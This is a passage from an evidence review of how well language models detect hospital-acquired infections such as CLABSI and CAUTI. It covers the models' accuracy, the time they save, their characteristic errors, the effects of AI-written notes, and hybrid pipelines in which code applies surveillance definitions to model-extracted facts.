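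The models that answered alone tended to classify cases as infections. That suits a screening tool, which several of the research teams wanted. It also makes sensitivity a poor headline figure, because a program that called every patient infected would score 100%. In *Can AI Improve Infection Prevention in Hospitals?*, Mason (2026) quotes Guillermo Rodriguez Nava, first author of the Stanford CLABSI trial, who puts the pooled sensitivity across published studies above 90%.

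Rodriguez Nava also expects that preventionists will need to review only the cases a model marks as positive, because its negatives are so reliable. The evidence for this is much better for surgical infections than for CLABSI. In the two surgical studies of prompted models, no known infection was among the negatives. In the Stanford CLABSI trial, the model gave 11 negative answers, and 4 were wrong. After the researchers added the missing facts, it gave 17, and 2 were wrong. The proportion of wrong negatives would be lower in a hospital where fewer candidates are real CLABSIs. If one in five were real, about 12% of the negatives would be wrong at the original accuracy and 3% at the improved accuracy. The reliability of a negative therefore depends on what information the model received, which a preventionist can't see from a list of negatives.

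The spread in specificity, from 35% to 76%, is probably weak evidence of which model is better, because GPT-4 Turbo produced the 35%, the 75% and, at the first Catalan hospital, 82%. The data, the hospital and the way the researchers posed the question differed between these results.

### How much time a model saves

The most dramatic time saving claimed is from the Stanford CLABSI trial, at 5 minutes for the model against 75 for a preventionist, but the two numbers measure different things. The 5 minutes covers pasting in two notes and some culture results and getting an answer. The 75 minutes is the average of eight preventionists' estimates for a full review, which varied widely (standard deviation 49 minutes). Most of the preventionists reported consulting more than five documents per case, including medication records and scans. Pasting the same documents into the model would take longer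 than 5 minutes, and a person might still have to check its answer.

Morgan and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they timed people doing the same job with and without the model. The median review took 14 minutes with the model's help and 25 minutes without. Staff rated 52% of the assisted reviews as low effort, compared with 21% of the unassisted ones. They also rated more of the assisted reviews as objective (72% against 61%), but that difference could be due to chance. In the related study of 52 VA infections, AlShanqeeti and colleagues found medians of 11.5 minutes with the model and 25 minutes without. So a model can realistically save around half the time per case when a person still makes the decision. Basnet and colleagues reported 5 to 7 minutes a chart for heart-device infections, which suggests the saving could be greater when reviewers let the model do most of the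 reading.

The time saved depends on the number of cases. An average US hospital has three or four CLABSIs a year and, with one real case in every five candidates, reviews fewer than 20 candidates. Saving 11 minutes on each would free about three hours a year. A large cancer centre would save much more. Surgical site infections could offer a larger saving because there are more charts to review, but that saving is also the least certain. Badia and colleagues spent six minutes per patient feeding notes to the model and recording its answers. At that rate, 5,299 operations would take 530 hours before anyone reviewed the positives. Tools with direct access to the record, such as Stanford's, remove most of that labour, so reviewing false positives becomes the main use of staff time. At 25 minutes a chart, Stanford's 1,576 false positives would take about 650 hours to dismiss, although many could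 probably be dismissed much faster.

### Live use and newer models

All the accuracy figures above come from retrospective tests on records whose outcome the hospital had already settled. Mustafa, Abu-Mahfouz and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for infection surveillance, risk stratification, and antimicrobial decision support*, reviewed 39 studies of AI for hospital infections published between January 2016 and January 2026, most of them on older kinds of machine learning. They found no randomised trials and no other robust comparisons under routine conditions. Retrospective tests leave out some difficulties of daily work. Notes arrive late, cultures are still pending, and a reviewer who relies on the tool for months may check it less carefully than a volunteer in a study.

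Hospitals have not waited for such trials. Rodriguez Nava says that many health systems are already deploying their own tools, some with a reported sensitivity of 100%, and warns that results from one hospital can be hard to reproduce in another. *Improving Surgical Site Infection Reporting using AI* (2025), a proposal from the University of California, San Francisco, describes a tool of this kind. It would run in the background each day, flag likely deep and organ-space infections and attach a short summary for the preventionist, who would confirm or override the flag. The early version used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model older than any in the table. In preliminary tests on some of the hospital's 2024 cases, it had a negative predictive value of 100%, meaning that none of the patients it cleared had a reported infection. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if 3% of patients have infections,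 a program that clears everyone still has a negative predictive value of 97%.

The UCSF team planned to run its tool alongside the existing software on new patients and compare the two. The field lacks this kind of test. *Retrospective validation study of a large language model approach to screening* (Pierce, Pak and colleagues, 2025), which the team published in December 2025, again used old records.

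In *Temporal Trends and Understanding the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence Abstraction Tool*, Seal, Abbey and colleagues studied colon surgery at a large academic centre that began using AI in its record system in 2023 to extract data for surveillance. The centre reports surgical infections to both NHSN and a registry run by the American College of Surgeons, and the two records for the same patient often differ. Seal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.37 in 2022, before the tool was introduced, and 0.57 in 2024. The rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), so the tool may have helped or had no effect. Agreement between the registries is also an indirect test of accuracy, since either one can be wrong, and Seal and colleagues do not specify whether the tool used a language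 model.

Live randomised trials are feasible, because researchers have run one on a related task. Clairyon (2026), a company that sells chart-reading software, announced the results of a trial in two emergency departments. Its language-model system checked whether the care of patients with severe sepsis had met a complicated national quality measure, and sent physicians feedback almost immediately. The system agreed with expert reviewers 92% of the time. Compliance was 82.9% in the group whose physicians received the feedback and 70.1% in the control group. These figures come from the company's press release, though the trial itself appeared in *JAMA Network Open*. Sepsis care has its own criteria, so the 92% can't be carried over to infection counts. A hospital group could still use the same trial design, assigning some wards or sites at random to model-assisted surveillance and having independent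 experts audit the counts from both groups.

No published study appears to have tested the models of late 2026 on real surveillance records. The newest model in any of this research is GPT-5.1 Thinking, which Alzyood and colleagues tested on invented cases with complete, well-organised data. The larger follow-up to the Catalan study will not change this, because it uses GPT-4o. Its registry entry, Hospital de Granollers' *Evaluation of ChatGPT-4 for the Detection of Surgical Site Infections*, lists 1,100 patients and a completion date of November 2025.

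The published figures therefore probably understate how well a current model would classify the same records, especially in telling a real infection from a note that merely mentions drainage or fluid, but by how much is unknown. A better model would still lack the laboratory results that Stanford's surgical tool never received, and it would still be scored against preventionists' determinations. Rerunning the old cases would be an easy first step in measuring the difference. Stanford and the VA presumably still have the records and the original determinations, and a hospital with a current model in its secure system could repeat the 40-patient trial in a few days, using the full charts this time.

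## What mistakes do the models make, and why?

Most of the models' mistakes are false alarms. Some happen because a model judges a case as a doctor would instead of applying the surveillance definition, others because it gets the order of events wrong, and many because its input lacks the fact that decides the case. A stronger model should apply the definitions better and make fewer mistakes with dates, but it cannot supply a missing culture result.

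### GPT-5.1 on 70 invented cases

Alzyood and colleagues tested how well a model applies the definitions when it has all the facts. They wrote 70 cases with complete, well-organised data, 28 of which met an NHSN definition. Besides CLABSI, CAUTI and SSI, the cases covered pneumonia in patients on ventilators and infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea, often after antibiotics. Fifty cases were ordinary, and the researchers designed the other 20 to make the rules on exclusions, time limits and thresholds hard to apply. The lead author, an infection control consultant, set the correct answers, and two co-authors checked them.

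The researchers uploaded the 2025 NHSN definitions and gave GPT-5.1 Thinking each case once with each of three prompts. The standard prompt asked for a yes or no and a brief reason. The structured prompt asked the model to summarise the findings, list the criteria the patient did and did not meet, and then decide. The constrained prompt required the model to check the rules explicitly and give a strict yes or no.

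The model classified 55 of the 70 cases correctly (78.6%) with the standard prompt, 62 (88.6%) with the structured prompt and 67 (95.7%) with the constrained prompt. It mistook 14 of the 42 non-infections for infections with the standard prompt, a false-positive rate of 33.3%, but only 3 (7.1%) with the constrained prompt. It missed at most one of the 28 real infections with any prompt. If one in five candidate cases were a real infection, a false-positive rate of 33.3% would more than double a hospital's infection count, and a rate of 7.1% would still raise it by over a quarter.

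The errors clustered in the difficult cases. Fifteen cases account for all 26 wrong answers. This follows from the published significance tests, which are possible only if the stricter prompts corrected some answers and introduced no new errors. The paper identifies 14 of the 15 cases by number, and all 14 are edge cases. So even with the standard prompt, the model got at least 49 of the 50 ordinary cases right, but at most 6 of the 20 edge cases.

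Alzyood and colleagues consider their accuracy figures an upper bound because real notes are less complete and less tidy, but this may be too pessimistic. Edge cases made up more than a quarter of the test, and if they are rarer among a hospital's real candidates, the overall percentages could be too high or too low. A cancer centre, where many patients have low white-cell counts and a damaged gut lining, would see some of these edge cases more often than a small community hospital.

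### Clinical sense in place of the rule

In several cases the model relied on clinical plausibility instead of the definition. The patient in Case 58 had diarrhoea and a stool sample that tested positive for *C. difficile* genes but negative for the toxin that makes people ill. The patient was also taking high-dose magnesium, which can also cause diarrhoea. The model classified this as a *C. difficile* infection. With the structured prompt, it mentioned the magnesium in its reasoning but gave the same answer.

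*Potential underreporting of treated patients using a Clostridioides difficile testing algorithm* concerns hospitals that run the gene test first and the toxin test second. These hospitals do not report patients who are positive on the gene test and negative on the toxin test, although doctors treat some of them. CDC explains that, under the reporting rules, the last test the laboratory performs on a stool sample decides whether the case counts. A hospital that runs only the gene test would therefore report the same patient, and no model can remove this difference between hospitals.

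The answer key is also questionable in places. In Case 67, the model diagnosed *C. difficile* infection in a patient with two loose stools, and the researchers marked it wrong because they required three. CDC's *Multidrug Resistant Organism and Clostridioides difficile MDROCDI LabID Event Reporting* defines the event hospitals report as a positive laboratory result on an unformed stool, with no minimum number of stools. By that definition, the model was right if the patient's stool test was positive.

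The model also made errors by treating thresholds and time limits as flexible. In Case 57, a urine culture grew 80,000 colony-forming units (roughly, living bacteria) per millilitre. A CAUTI requires at least 100,000, but with the standard prompt the model counted the case as one. Under CDC rules, a bloodstream infection can be a CLABSI only if the line was in place on the date of event or the day before. In Case 63, staff had removed the line three days before the date of event. With the structured prompt, the model described this timeline and still answered CLABSI.

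The constrained prompt removed every error of this kind, which suggests that the model could compare the numbers but did not treat the thresholds as binding until the prompt explicitly required it. Alzyood and colleagues conclude that trouble with thresholds may reflect limits in how language models reason, not just the wording of prompts. Their results support that explanation for errors with exclusions, but not for errors with thresholds.

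Errors about the source of an infection were harder to correct. In Case 62, a patient with pneumonia had *Streptococcus pneumoniae* in both sputum and blood, so the bloodstream infection was secondary to the pneumonia. The model attributed the infection to the central line under the standard prompt but gave the right source under a stricter one. No prompt corrected the error in Case 51, in which a patient had *Klebsiella pneumoniae* in the blood, abdominal pain, and scans that pointed to a source in the abdomen.

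The model also got case 61 wrong under all three prompts, answering CLABSI each time. The patient had very few infection-fighting white cells, severe inflammation of the mucous membranes and *Enterococcus faecium* in the blood, a combination that the researchers' key places under the mucosal barrier injury exclusion. The third error left under the constrained prompt must have been a *C. difficile* case, judging by the error counts for each type of infection. All three remaining errors were false positives.

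Applying one of these exclusions takes more steps than checking a threshold. To attribute an infection to another site, the model has to consider that site, find its definition, check that the patient meets it, match the organisms, and then withdraw a CLABSI answer that already seemed complete. In *Spot the BSI Understanding the Bloodstream Infection Event Definition*, CDC tells staff to rule out a secondary infection before they classify a bloodstream infection as primary. CDC's audit instructions, *CLABSI 2025 MRAT Instructions*, require a completed checklist for the other site, and a prompt could require the same checklist.

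A stronger model would probably manage these steps better. Stevenson and colleagues' children's hospital study (abstract reproduced by IVTeam) offers some evidence that models can manage them, since it reports good results for secondary infections. But a stronger model would not settle disputes about the rule itself. Alzyood and colleagues concede that attributing a source involves some subjective judgement. *National Healthcare Safety Network… we need to talk…* (Ellsworth, Zeichner Ostrosky and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing from a review at one hospital that the current definitions label bacteraemias with various other causes as CLABSIs. If so, a model that applied the definitions perfectly would also label those cases as CLABSIs.

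No one appears to have tested a later model on these cases. The cases and answers are public, so a hospital could repeat the test cheaply, although a new model's training data may include them. Stricter wording alone corrected the answers in 12 of the 15 cases, so a model that follows written rules more closely should get most of them right without special prompting. Cases 51 and 61 would be more informative about whether a new model has improved.

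### The order of events

A model reading a real chart has to work out the order of events, which the researchers had already done in the invented cases. This step caused most of GPT-4o's errors in the VA study of heart-device infections. Basnet and colleagues found that the model got the timing or attribution wrong in 7 of the 50 infections. An infection counted as procedure-related only if it occurred within 90 days of the procedure and had not been present beforehand.

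At first, the model found the right procedure date in 43 of the 50 charts and the right culture date in 49. Its dates improved after the researchers added infection-related keywords to the prompt and explained how to judge when an infection began. Even so, it produced a correct timeline in only 42 cases. It got the type of infection wrong in one of those, leaving 41 fully correct, which is the 82% sensitivity the researchers report. This figure may overstate the model's accuracy, since they seem to have refined the prompts on the same charts they scored, and they picked out the relevant notes by hand.

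The order of events is hard to reconstruct because notes often describe things that happened on other days. Suppose a note from 20 May reads "pocket red since last week, generator changed in March, washout Friday". The model has to turn three phrases into dates and decide whether Friday's operation has happened or is still planned. If a doctor copies the text into the next week's note, "last week" now refers to the wrong week. The operation that preceded the infection and the one that treated it also appear close together, so they are easy to confuse. GPT-4o-mini made a similar mistake in the Stanford study of surgical infections by Miranti and colleagues, raising false alarms for some patients whose surgery had been for an existing infection.

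Under surveillance rules, a small mistake about dates can change how an infection is classified. If a model overlooks a single fever, the date of event can move from the second day in hospital to the third, and the hospital then has to count an infection that was present on admission as hospital-acquired.

Newer models should make fewer of these errors than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Some of the work does not need a language model. The VA had identified the procedures through billing codes, so the dates the model got wrong were probably already in a database. Basnet and colleagues suggest that other types of model may handle timelines better.

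### Facts that never reached the model

The model got only one culture date wrong in the VA study, and none of the researchers' changes to the prompt corrected it. Staff outside the VA system had taken the culture, and the model had no access to the result.

Gaps like these also caused 11 of the 17 disagreements in the Stanford CLABSI trial, *Performance of a large language model for identifying central line-associated bloodstream infections*. In four cases, the missing information was that the patient had arrived with the infection. In another four, it was that cultures from elsewhere in the body pointed to a different source. In the last three, it was the status of the line or signs such as fever and shock.

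The other six disagreements were mistakes about organisms or sources. For instance, GPT-4 Turbo classed *Brachybacterium* as a skin bacterium, although NHSN does not list it as one. It also counted a temperature of 37.8 °C with a fast pulse as a fever, although the threshold is above 38 °C. The model did not have the NHSN rules, so these six errors are a poor guide to how a current model would perform with the manual.

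The table sorts the errors in three of the studies by cause, including the Barnes-Jewish study of CAUTIs by Nordman and colleagues.

| Test | Wrong or disputed answers | Deciding fact missing | Model misread a note or misapplied a rule | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzyood and colleagues, standard prompt | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Stanford CLABSI trial | 17 | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| Nordman and colleagues | 70 | 15 | 7 | 48 |

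Of the 48 disagreements in the last column, the preventionists' original determination was wrong in 40, and the other 8 arose from the fixed rules or from the data around the model. So in the two studies of real records, the language model was clearly at fault in 13 of 87 disagreements. The researchers assigned these causes after the fact, so they may have been too generous to the model. The Stanford researchers checked their explanation by supplying the missing facts, but those at Barnes-Jewish did not, and some of the 15 "missing" symptoms there may have been a preventionist's interpretation of something in the chart.

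A stronger model might at least report missing facts more often. GPT-4o did so once in the VA study. When the researchers asked what type of infection a patient had, it answered that definitive imaging results "were not provided" and that the infection could be in the device pocket or the heart. They scored this as an error because the patient had a mixed infection. The answer would still help a reviewer more than a confident guess, because it indicates what to look for in the chart.

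Giving the model the whole chart can also increase false positives. When GPT-4o searched full notes for symptoms at Barnes-Jewish, the combined system had a specificity of 86.5%, compared with 93.5% when it received only excerpts around relevant terms. Sensitivity was about the same. Nordman and colleagues point to language models' known tendency to overlook material in the middle of a long text. Newer models may handle long texts better, but the notes are also getting longer.

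### Notes that software wrote

Many clinicians now use ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note, so a model that reads charts for infections will increasingly read text that another model wrote. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments. The scribe's notes scored higher than the clinicians' own for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians who audited their own notes found occasional invented details and omissions. Omissions were the most common error in other studies cited there.

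Scribes can also pass on other people's mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* used simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 errors. One commercial scribe carried 11 of them into the note, including 8 of the 10 errors in relaying what the patient had said. The other carried 12, including all 10 of those errors. If such an error left out a complaint of pain needed to meet the CAUTI definition, that evidence would be missing from the note used for surveillance.

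Most of this research took place in outpatient clinics. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, which describes itself as the first study of scribes in intensive care, notes that existing documentation there often leaves out data too. Scribes may therefore record some data that existing notes miss, while leaving out other data that those notes would include.

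*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026), published in November, tested what happens when one model is given text written by another. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci altered the notes from 300 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III, a research database that predates AI-written notes. They then had seven models with freely downloadable weights write the section of the discharge summary that describes the patient's stay.

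The researchers first tested the effect of "note bloat", the build-up of redundant text. They inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes, making up 5% to 50% of a record. For comparison, they inserted equal lengths of copied human text or template filler at the same points. Only the AI summaries made the output consistently worse. Another model rated accuracy on a five-point scale. When summaries made up 50% of the record, the main test model scored 0.47 points lower than with copied text and 0.43 lower than with filler.

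The effect was modest, about half the normal variation between runs on the same record, but all seven models' outputs became less similar to the doctors' own summaries. Having an AI reword the copied notes did not measurably reduce that similarity, so the drop came from the content of the AI summaries, not their style. The AI summaries led to longer outputs with more statements absent from the doctor's version, though hardly more that contradicted it.

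The researchers then tested "diagnostic overcall", in which an AI tool records a diagnosis as an open possibility when the chart does not support it. For each admission, they chose a diagnosis absent from the record, and a model added it to one note in hedged terms, such as "cannot be excluded". For the control record, the same model reworded the same passage without adding the diagnosis.

The main test model, Gemma-4-26B, repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when that diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. Among five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. The models almost always kept the hedged wording, and stated the diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. Standard quality scores barely changed, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would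 not notice the problem.

A doctor on the team checked 24 pairs of summaries and agreed with the automatic scoring on 22. However, the doctor judged only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses to be genuine overcalls, since the chart gave reasonable grounds for most of the rest. The headline rates therefore partly measure the repetition of sensible suspicions. Seven of the 14 genuine overcalls reached the summary, and the doctor thought that 5 of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. (The sample deliberately included many repeated diagnoses, so seven in 14 is not an estimate of how often this happens.)

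A stronger model may not help here, and could do worse. The two models with the most accurate summaries repeated the most overcalls, and the least accurate model repeated the fewest. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but one is plausible because the prompt told the models to preserve any uncertainty in the notes. A model that repeated "possible pneumonia" was following that instruction. To leave the phrase out, it would have needed some sign that no clinician had ever suspected pneumonia, and the record contained none.

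Liu and colleagues did not test infection surveillance, where the risk would depend on the definition of infection. The CLABSI and CAUTI criteria do not include a clinician's diagnosis, so a note of "possible line infection" should not affect the count if the model follows the rules. Basnet and colleagues point out that the criteria for surgical site infections do include a clinician's diagnosis, and in their study they counted any heart-device infection that a clinician had diagnosed and treated. Under definitions like these, a suspicion that a scribe added and a busy doctor failed to delete could help cause a case to be reported as an infection. To guard against that, the record system would have to mark sentences written by software, so that a reviewer could ask the doctor whether they had really suspected an infection.

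## Can fixed rules take over the steps that models get wrong?

Fixed rules can take over most of the work with dates, thresholds and simple exclusions. In the largest test on infection records, though, they improved accuracy less than selecting better input for the model did. The stronger reason to use them is that a reviewer can see how the system reached a determination and rerun it.

In a hybrid system, the language model answers narrow questions about the notes, such as whether anyone recorded flank pain on a given day. Ordinary code, not the model, then determines whether the case counts by applying the surveillance definition to those answers and to the temperatures, culture results and catheter dates from the record system.

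CAUTI suits this arrangement because most of its definition consists of counts and thresholds. CDC's *Urinary Tract Infection* (2026) requires a catheter for more than two consecutive days, at least 100,000 colony-forming units per millilitre of a bacterium in the urine, and at least one listed sign or symptom. A catheter present for any part of a calendar day counts for that day, and the count restarts only after a full day without one. Fever above 38.0 °C counts whatever its cause, so code can check it from the temperature record. Tenderness over the bladder or kidneys also counts, but staff usually record it in free text. For that reason, *Automating surveillance for healthcare-associated infections* classed CAUTI as only "partially automatable".

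### A determination that shows its steps

In an invented example, a patient has a urinary catheter inserted on 3 March and removed at 10 a.m. on 9 March. That afternoon, a nurse records that the patient has had burning on urination since the removal, and a urine sample taken the same day grows *E. coli*. The patient's temperature never exceeds 37.6 °C. A hybrid system could produce a log like this one, which resembles the list of elements and dates in CDC's *2026 NHSN Urinary Tract Infection UTI Checklist* (2026).

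| Step | Done by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Catheter in place more than two days | Code | Met, 3 to 9 March |
| Eligible urine culture | Code | Met, 9 March |
| Fever above 38.0 °C | Code | Not met, highest 37.6 °C |
| Other symptom in the notes | Model | Burning on urination, 9 March, with the nurse's words quoted |
| Symptom allowed by the definition | Code | Rejected, catheter in place on 9 March |
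| Determination | Code | Not a CAUTI |

The determination is wrong, and the fifth line shows why. A catheter can itself cause burning, so CDC disregards that symptom while the catheter is in place. But CDC's *CAUTI 2025 MRAT Instructions* allow burning to be counted if it occurs after the catheter is removed, even on the same day. The code compared dates and ignored times. A reviewer can spot this error quickly, and a programmer can correct it for every later patient. If a model had given the same answer in a paragraph of reasoning, nobody could be sure that changing the prompt would prevent the next such error.

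Code also gives the same determination for the same facts. The model's reading may still vary, especially after a hospital changes models, but staff could use the stored facts to tell whether a jump in the count came from the reading or from the rules. When CDC revises a definition, staff could apply the new version to last year's facts to see how much of the change in their rate is due to the new wording.

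The quoted words in the fourth line also let code check the model's evidence. In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) built a system for emergency risk scores in which the model had to support each fact with an exact quotation from the note. Code searched the note for the quotation and discarded the fact if the quotation was missing. This catches invented evidence, though a model can still misinterpret a sentence it has quoted correctly.

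### The Barnes-Jewish pipeline

The most complete test of a hybrid on infection records is the CAUTI study by Nordman and colleagues. Barnes-Jewish Hospital already had software that flagged patients with a positive urine culture, a urinary catheter and no confirmed urinary infection in the previous 14 days. From January 2021 to June 2024, the software flagged 1,155 possible cases in 1,007 patients. The researchers kept each patient's first case and excluded those with more than two organisms or with missing catheter dates, although a live system would have to handle missing dates. Infection preventionists had counted 291 of the remaining 919 cases as CAUTIs.

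For each case, the pipeline first gathered the structured data: catheter dates, urine cultures and flowsheets, which are grids where staff enter temperatures and standard phrases about symptoms. It also collected five types of clinical note from the seven-day infection window.

The next stage, retrieval, selected the passages for GPT-4o to read. A method called CLEAR used a small language model to mark the medical terms in each note and kept those close in meaning to the CAUTI symptoms. It added synonyms from a medical vocabulary and a hand-made list, then extracted each match with the 150 words on either side. GPT-4o received these excerpts and was asked whether the patient had any of the listed symptoms on a particular date.

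In the last stage, code combined the model's answers with the symptoms from the flowsheets and set the date of event, the day on which the first element of the definition appeared. It then checked that the catheter had been in place for more than two days by that date and was either still in place or had been removed the day before. The code classified a case as a CAUTI if it passed these checks and had an eligible symptom.

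An error by the model can therefore pass through correct code and change the result. Suppose a catheter is inserted on 3 March and flank pain begins on 6 March, the day of the culture. If the model dates the pain to 4 March, the date of event moves to the catheter's second day, and the code applies its rule correctly to the wrong date and rules out a CAUTI.

### What each part contributed

Nordman and colleagues compared six ways of classifying the same cases, using the preventionists' original determinations as the reference standard. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

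| Method | Infections found, of 291 | False positives, of 628 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever rule alone | 226 | 18 | 77.7% | 97.1% |
| Fever plus key phrases in flowsheets | 234 | 30 | 80.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o reads whole notes, code decides | 258 | 85 | 88.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o reads passages from ordinary retrieval, code decides | 244 | 39 | 83.9% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o reads passages from CLEAR, code decides | 262 | 41 | 90.0% | 93.5% |
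| GPT-4o decides | 258 | 86 | 88.7% | 86.3% |

The fever rule does surprisingly well without a language model. Of the 244 cases it flagged, preventionists had confirmed 226. But it missed 65 infections, nearly a quarter of the total. The best hybrid caught a net 36 more infections than the rule but produced 23 more false positives. Symptoms in free text also helped in an earlier study cited by van der Werff and colleagues, where adding them to laboratory data raised the positive predictive value from 38.9% to 71.9%.

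The third and last rows are the closest test of whether code applies the definition better than a model, and they differ by one false positive. In the last row, GPT-4o received a prepared summary of the cultures, symptom timeline and catheter dates instead of raw notes, along with the definition written out step by step. With this help, a 2024 model applied the CAUTI rules about as well as code did, judging by total errors, though the two methods may have erred on different patients.

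Most of the hybrid's advantage came from retrieval. With the rules unchanged, switching from whole notes to CLEAR passages cut false positives from 85 to 41, a drop too large to be chance. The switch also caught four more infections, though that difference could easily be chance. But retrieval can discard the sentence that decides the case. The system missed 33 infections when GPT-4o read the whole notes and 47 with the ordinary retrieval method, which split notes into 200-word blocks and passed on the five closest in meaning to each symptom.

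CLEAR had already done well on other subjects. Lopez, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) used it with six language models in *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction* to extract 18 facts, such as depression, homelessness and pneumonia, from about 20,000 notes. They scored the answers with F1, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and is 1 for a perfect reader. The average was 0.90 with CLEAR, 0.86 with ordinary retrieval and 0.79 with full notes. CLEAR also cut the text the models had to process by about 80% compared with full notes. Lopez and colleagues attributed the gain to shorter inputs and to ordinary retrieval ranking the useful passages too low. All six models are now old, and a current one may lose less accuracy when it reads the whole chart. Barnes-Jewish could test this by putting a newer model into the same pipeline and changing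 nothing else.

### Does code still beat a strong model?

Code outperformed a small open model at applying lung cancer treatment guidelines in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Like surveillance definitions, these guidelines have written conditions and branches. The researchers gave code and the model the same patient facts, then compared the guideline scenario each selected with the one implied by clinicians' plans. Code agreed in 79.9% of cases and the model, with its best prompt, in 59.5%. Instructing the model to reason step by step did not help, and adding nine worked examples reduced agreement to 35.4%.

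Their code was also fragile. In a separate test, where a model first had to extract the facts, the code chose the right scenario in 67.0% of cases. When the researchers replaced the structured facts with a free-text profile and let the model estimate the cancer's stage, accuracy fell to 24.7%, although the rules were the same.

The hybrid's advantage in accuracy largely disappears against a frontier model. Vera Zúñiga compared a hybrid with Claude Opus 5.5 handling the whole task on 1,200 invented emergency cases. Both could question a simulated clinician. The hybrid placed 99.4% of patients in the right risk category, and Claude Opus 5.5 placed 99.6%. When the clinician sometimes answered wrongly or not at all, the hybrid placed 87.0% correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 placed 83.5%. Vera Zúñiga bases the case for the hybrid mainly on safety, repeatability and auditing, and does not argue that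 it is more accurate than a capable model. The hybrid also worked with a model small enough to run on a laptop, which could suit a hospital that wants to keep its notes on site.

These percentages come from risk scores and cancer guidelines, so they don't carry over to infections. But GPT-5.1 Thinking applied nearly all the thresholds correctly when Alzyood and colleagues used their strictest prompt. If a hospital has a current model, code will probably add little accuracy on a simple definition like CAUTI, and the hospital should judge the code on whether staff can check and correct the system.

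Coded rules can hide missing information. If a note doesn't mention a symptom, a program that accepts only yes or no will record "no". In Vera Zúñiga's study of risk scores, treating missing facts as normal put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. The remedy there was to add a third value, "unknown", and ask the clinician whenever the missing fact could change the result.

Surveillance needs a slightly different version. CDC counts bladder tenderness only if the medical record documents it during the infection window, so the element is not met if the complete chart doesn't mention it. But if the model received only part of the chart, the symptom may be documented in the rest. A hybrid could record which notes it received and mark a case as unresolved when one is missing and a symptom would decide the result. It would not need to do this for every patient, because a report of flank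 pain usually can't change the result if the patient already has a qualifying fever or the catheter was in for only one day.

### The disagreements, re-examined

When experts reviewed the 70 disagreements at Barnes-Jewish, they found that 32 of the 41 cases counted as false positives met the definition and 8 of the 29 counted as misses did not. This brings the total to 315 infections (291 − 8 + 32), of which the system found 294. The resulting sensitivity of 93.3% and specificity of 98.5% match the paper's table. The abstract reports 93.6% and 98.6%, which don't match the published counts, but the difference is too small to matter.

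The experts rechecked only the best hybrid's disagreements. Some of the 86 false positives from GPT-4o alone may also have been real infections, so its 86.3% specificity should be compared with the hybrid's original 93.5%, not its 98.5% after rechecking.

In 15 of the 21 remaining misses, the system never received the deciding symptom. The other six had the same fault as the invented example above, where the catheter was in place on the day of the symptom but had come out by the time staff noted the symptom. Using the time of removal as well as the date would catch those six and raise sensitivity to about 95%, if the hospital records removal times reliably.

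In seven of the nine remaining false positives, GPT-4o misjudged the cause of a symptom. For example, it counted low back pain from a fractured vertebra and flank pain from inflamed muscle. Of the other two patients, one had too few bacteria in the urine to be a candidate, and the other had arrived at the hospital with the infection. Code could catch both errors with better data or an extra check.

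### Reviewing only the 303 positives

Reviewing only the system's positives would have eliminated the review of 616 of the 919 charts, about two-thirds. Over three and a half years, that is three or four fewer charts to review each week. Nordman and colleagues report that preventionists at the hospital spend up to six hours a week on CAUTI surveillance, so someone who spent all six on these charts would save about four hours.

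The hospital's total would have risen only from 291 to 294, but 29 patients would have left the list and 32 would have joined it. A stable count after a hospital adopts a new system is therefore poor evidence that the system identifies the same patients.

The 616 charts closed as negative would contain 21 real infections, or about one in 29. Among the 303 positive charts left open, reviewers would find nine false positives, or about one in 34. A rule that sends only the positives to a reviewer would therefore find no more errors per chart than reviewing negatives chosen at random. (The surgical tool tested by Miranti and colleagues differs because most of its positives had no known infection.) Moving some of the reviews to the negatives would recover some of the missed infections, but the reviewer would need the full chart, since the system's excerpts would not contain the symptom in 15 of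 the 21 cases.

### What the rules leave unsettled

All of this comes from one large academic hospital. Its preventionists helped choose the note types, and the hand-made list of terms may suit how its staff write. Another hospital's flowsheets may not contain the same symptom phrases. The pipeline also omits a second kind of reportable CAUTI, in which a patient without symptoms has matching bacteria in the urine and blood, because it does not use blood cultures. Blood culture results are structured data, so they should be easy to add.

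Coded rules have to be updated when definitions change, and the amount of work depends on the infection. CDC's January 2026 changes mostly clarified the wording of the CAUTI chapter, so a correct program would have needed little or no revision. The surgical chapter changed more. One criterion for superficial infections now requires that a doctor open or drain the wound, that antibiotics start within two days and last at least two days, and that the patient have a symptom such as new pain or swelling. Code can check the antibiotics from medication records, but the reason for opening a wound may be recorded only in a note.

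CLABSI would take the most work to code, because the program must include the definitions of the other infections that could have spread to the blood. This year CDC lengthened the window for bone infections, which also lengthened the period in which a bloodstream infection can count as secondary to one. A program without this change would report some of these secondary infections as CLABSIs at every hospital that used it, and would not flag them as uncertain.

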